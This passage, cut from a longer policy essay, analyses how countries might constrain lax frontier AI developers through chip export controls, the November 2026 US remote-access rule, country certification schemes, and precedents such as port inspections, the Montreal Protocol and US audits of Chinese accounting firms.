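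In 2024 Belfield thought that chips were being smuggled on a fairly small scale and that China was years from making its own advanced chips in large numbers. Later evidence on smuggling is less reassuring. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

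If those chips were all Nvidia H100s, a common chip at the time, and ran together at 40% of their maximum speed, they could complete 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold, in about three weeks. They are scattered among many buyers, but the estimate suggests that a determined developer could obtain enough chips for a large training run, at a price.

China was still making few AI chips in 2025. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. But export controls guarantee Huawei a market at home, so the threat of withholding chips will probably weaken the longer governments use it.

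Developers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a leading lab's chips would reach the leader's present level in a little over two years. The leader would have improved its models by then, which matters for commercial or military competition. But if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, withholding chips only delays the danger. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 almost four years after the United States first restricted chip sales to China.

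### The American rules of November 2026

The United States already decides who may buy most of these chips. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a rule to stop Chinese companies getting round the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

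According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt, subject to regular reports.

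The threshold for "significant" computing equals about 760 H100s. A single data centre just below it would need about ten years to complete 10^26 operations. A developer could finish in three months by renting from more than 40 such data centres, but the bureau counts linked data centres as one, and training a model across unconnected sites would be very hard.

Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It could respond by restricting imports from their countries, requiring more licences or blacklisting companies.

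It is unclear how well officials will enforce this. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records that might show whether the government mishandled the case.

A more basic limitation of the rule as a way to discipline lax developers is that it depends on the customer's nationality. Chinese labs face the same restrictions however thoroughly they test their models, and American labs face none even if they do no testing. If Lab C is Chinese, it cannot regain access to chips by becoming careful. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, he asked for 25% of the revenue but did not ask for safety testing.

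The department could attach a safety condition to the licences. For example, it could license a data centre in Malaysia only if customers that train frontier models there let an independent body test the models. That would give C's Malaysian competitors a reason to be careful, but China's developers would respond only if the United States were willing to sell chips to those that complied. Belfield argues that a Secure Chips Agreement would be less hostile to China than the present controls because it would allow such sales. American officials who restrict chips mainly to slow China's military would probably not agree to sell on those terms.

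### Certifying countries instead of companies

A broader proposal comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They would set up an International AI Organization, which would work as follows:

1. The organisation agrees minimum standards for how countries regulate frontier AI.
2. Each country's own regulator licenses its developers and large data centres, and punishes those that break the rules. Data centres may not rent computing to an unlicensed developer.
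3. The organisation checks whether the country has adopted the standards and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell them chips and other things needed to build AI.

Suppose certified countries buy $6 billion of C's services a year. If C's home country loses its certificate, C loses about $2.4 billion of profit, nearly five times what it gains by being careless. Careful developers in the same country lose their foreign customers too. That is unfair to them, but it gives them a strong reason to demand that their government regulate C.

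Governments often fail to enforce international agreements because each would rather leave the unpleasant work to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with uncertified states could lose its own certificate. They also want the organisation to inspect companies on behalf of countries that cannot afford an expert regulator, which would make joining cheaper for poorer countries.

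Similar systems exist in aviation and finance. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's government does not supervise them to international standards, however good an individual airline is. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they note that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

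The proposal has several weaknesses. International inspectors might learn a developer's secrets and pass them to a rival country. National regulators would reduce this danger by keeping most of the details to themselves, but then the organisation would have to trust them. Customs officers can't tell whether a foreign company used an uncertified model to design a car or write its software. And the great powers, which agree that fewer countries should have nuclear weapons, agree much less about AI.

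The United States is the hardest problem. It is home to most leading developers but has no federal law requiring them to test their models, so a strict organisation might have to refuse it a certificate. Other members would then have to give up American AI, which most of them could not replace. A scheme that began without the United States would therefore have to start with weak standards or restrict only AI from countries whose models its members could do without.

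### Three precedents

#### Port inspections of foreign ships

A shipowner can register a ship in a country that hardly inspects it, much as a developer might move to a country with lax rules. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and the countries can ban a ship from their ports after repeated detentions. They apply the main safety treaties even to ships registered in countries that never signed them.

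The countries also rank each other's registries, and since 2011 a ship's risk rating has determined how often inspectors board it. They generally board high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ones every two or three years, so a well-ranked registry saves the owner time and money.

Inspectors detained ships in about one in ten inspections in the mid-1990s and about one in thirty by 2019, though newer ships and better targeting may explain some of the change. *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (2008), by Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff, provides stronger evidence. It examined about 4,000 Swedish inspections and found 63% fewer faults at a ship's next inspection.

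Regulators could treat AI models as port inspectors treat foreign ships, by testing any model that a company offers to local customers, regardless of where the company trained it. They would not need help from the developer's government. But tests for dangerous AI are still unreliable, whereas inspectors know what a sound hull looks like. A developer that doesn't need European customers can also avoid European tests by staying out of that market, just as many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil under obscure flags never call at European ports.

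#### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required member countries to cut their use of chemicals, mainly CFCs, that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990 members could not import these chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-members either. Members later stopped importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from non-members. A country outside the treaty could still trade normally with members if it showed that it met the same limits.

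Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members. The threat grew as more countries joined, because once most large markets were members, a country that stayed out lost both suppliers and customers.

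However, it is hard to say how many countries would have joined because of the trade rules alone. Members also offered poorer countries ten extra years to comply and a fund that has since approved more than $4 billion. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if other countries did not.

Advanced chips resemble CFCs in that a few companies make them, but AI products are harder to police. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. The proposal by Trager and colleagues would face the same difficulty with goods designed by uncertified AI. It would be more practical to start by restricting both direct access to foreign models and products that need those models to run.

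Cheating on CFCs also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell quickly. A secret training run uses a lot of electricity, but nobody can measure from abroad whether the developer skipped its safety tests.

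#### Chinese companies and American auditors

Since 2002, American law has required inspections of the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. China refused to let the inspectors see its accounting firms' papers, citing state secrets and sovereignty. The United States tolerated this for years while more than 200 Chinese companies sold shares in New York.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if American inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened this to two years. Because officials had little discretion, the threat was more believable than one a president could quietly drop.

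China gave way in August 2022 and signed an agreement that let the Americans choose which audits to inspect and see the complete papers. More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. In December the Americans announced that they had been given full access, which removed the immediate threat. The inspectors found serious faults in seven of the eight audits they examined, and in 2023 the regulator fined three Chinese accounting firms a total of $7.9 million.

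This is the most encouraging precedent for inspecting Lab C, because a foreign government, China's, agreed to show confidential papers to outsiders after first refusing. The companies at risk were worth about $1 trillion, China's economy was weak, and the demand had a clear deadline and way to end the threat. Requiring C's country to admit AI inspectors before C could sell abroad might work if the market were as valuable.

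But a shopping website's accounts are much less sensitive than the inside of a leading AI lab. Just before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including the oil company PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. Many analysts thought they were leaving to keep their papers from the inspectors. China might similarly open its consumer AI companies to inspection and keep its most important labs closed.

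### Evidence on leakage

The critics fear that strict countries will lose their AI industry to lax ones before any of these schemes takes effect. Economists have studied for decades whether environmental rules drive industry abroad in this way. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) and found some loss of trade, jobs and factories, mainly in polluting industries that use a lot of energy. The effect was small compared with other influences on where companies locate.

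Individual cases can be serious even when the average effect is small. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015) that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto climate treaty increased the carbon in their imports from countries without such targets by about 8%. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022), Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that after the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, American companies sent more used batteries to Mexico for recycling, and the health of babies born near the Mexican plants got worse.

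Some differences between AI and batteries make regulation more likely to push business abroad, and others make it less likely. A customer can switch to a foreign chatbot in minutes, with no freight to pay. But Lab A's safety programme costs only 2% of its revenue, and a lab can't easily move its researchers and data centres. Most importantly, a company could escape the American lead limit by using a factory in Mexico, whereas the EU's AI Act still applies to a developer that moves abroad if it keeps selling to Europeans.

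Leakage also has to be large to make a rule useless. Suppose a rule halves the danger from each of B's users, but some of them switch to C, which is as dangerous as B used to be. The total danger still falls unless every user switches. If C is twice as dangerous as B was, the rule does harm only when more than a third switch. This calculation works for everyday misuse, where more users mean more harm, but less well for a disaster that a single model could cause, where the number of users hardly matters.

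### Trade law and retaliation

Members of the World Trade Organization may not discriminate arbitrarily between each other's products, but they can restrict trade to protect health, safety and national security. Trager and colleagues believe that restrictions on uncertified AI could comply with these rules. A country might have to show that the danger was serious, that the restriction helped to reduce it, and that a less restrictive measure would not be enough.

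The closest case concerns a ban the United States imposed in the 1990s on shrimps from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization, whose Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the aim was legitimate but the ban was unfair, partly because the United States had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the Asian countries only four months. The ban also required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme. The Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001, after the United States had agreed to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well and had tried seriously to negotiate.

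An AI certification scheme would therefore be legally safer if it accepted different national rules that achieved the same result, and if it gave every country the same time and help to comply. Basing the scheme on international standards would also help, because the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade favours rules based on them.

*Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds a potential conflict between the EU AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI and the WTO agreements on services and technical barriers to trade. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* notes that it is still unsettled whether generative AI is a good or a service, which determines which trade rules apply. Governments have usually made weaker commitments about services than about goods.

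A country that loses such a case may not have to change anything soon. The United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A losing government can therefore often avoid a final ruling by appealing.

Retaliation is the more serious constraint. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that gave it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories within days. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers around the world needed them, and some had to cut production. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

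The United States has also faced retaliation. In autumn 2025 it extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks both governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year. A country that wants to withhold chips from C should first check what C's country could withhold in return. Acting jointly with other countries helps, because a group is harder to retaliate against.

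### International agreement at the end of 2026

No existing agreement comes close to a certification scheme. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose signatories accept that no state or company can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries and ten companies signed the call. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among them, and promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power.

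The United States and China did not sign the agreement, and neither did Google or Meta. The two governments with legal power over almost every frontier developer have therefore promised nothing under it. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Both the United States and China are members.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He cannot oblige any country to take part. A year is short but possible. Governments negotiated the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization in about a month in 1944, though they were under pressure from the war and mostly agreed on what makes an aeroplane safe.

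In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Qiao and colleagues say its purposes include promoting safe AI, but they don't mention any power to certify countries or restrict trade. If this organization and a Western group each developed standards, a developer might choose whichever were easier to meet.

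Their report, which the World Internet Conference published in November, also shows how few arrangements countries have for working across borders. More than half of the 24 countries assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods. But fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had them for recognising each other's certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders. A similar share had them for warning other countries of incidents and holding joint exercises.

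The researchers relied on public information, so they may have missed confidential cooperation between governments. They also combined certificates, disputes and enforcement in one score, so it is impossible to tell how many countries could enforce a foreign decision against a developer, though it is probably fewer than seven.

### What middle powers can do

Anton Leicht thinks countries without a frontier AI developer should concentrate on how people use AI within their own borders, and sees little point in their trying to constrain developers elsewhere. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht thinks that no international agreement can bind the American government, that enforcing the EU's rules against American companies is politically risky, and that such efforts are now counterproductive as well as weak. AI already disrupts these countries while earning them little, and Leicht fears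 that a misguided pursuit of sovereignty will leave them on a "permanent periphery".

Schwab and colleagues, who mapped the laws of twenty such jurisdictions, partly agree. They accept that no middle power can write a binding treaty for frontier labs on its own, but argue that these countries can build the practical arrangements a treaty would need, such as common incident reports and evaluators with legal powers. Countries can also close many gaps in their own laws before anyone agrees which AI abilities to ban.

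Leicht is right about most middle powers acting alone. Kenya, for example, cannot make OpenAI or Moonshot AI do anything expensive. But his argument is less convincing for countries that supply the AI industry. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, South Korea makes much of the world's high-speed memory, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and machines. No frontier developer could keep up for long without these supplies. Withholding them from American companies would be dangerous for countries that depend on the United States for defence, and Washington could cut off the American parts in ASML's machines. But these countries could have American support if they acted against a lax Chinese developer.

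Timing may matter more than power. According to a Chatham House study cited by Schwab and colleagues, serious coordination can be expected only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. The ozone negotiations followed a similar pattern. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little more than research and sharing information. Two months later British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987.
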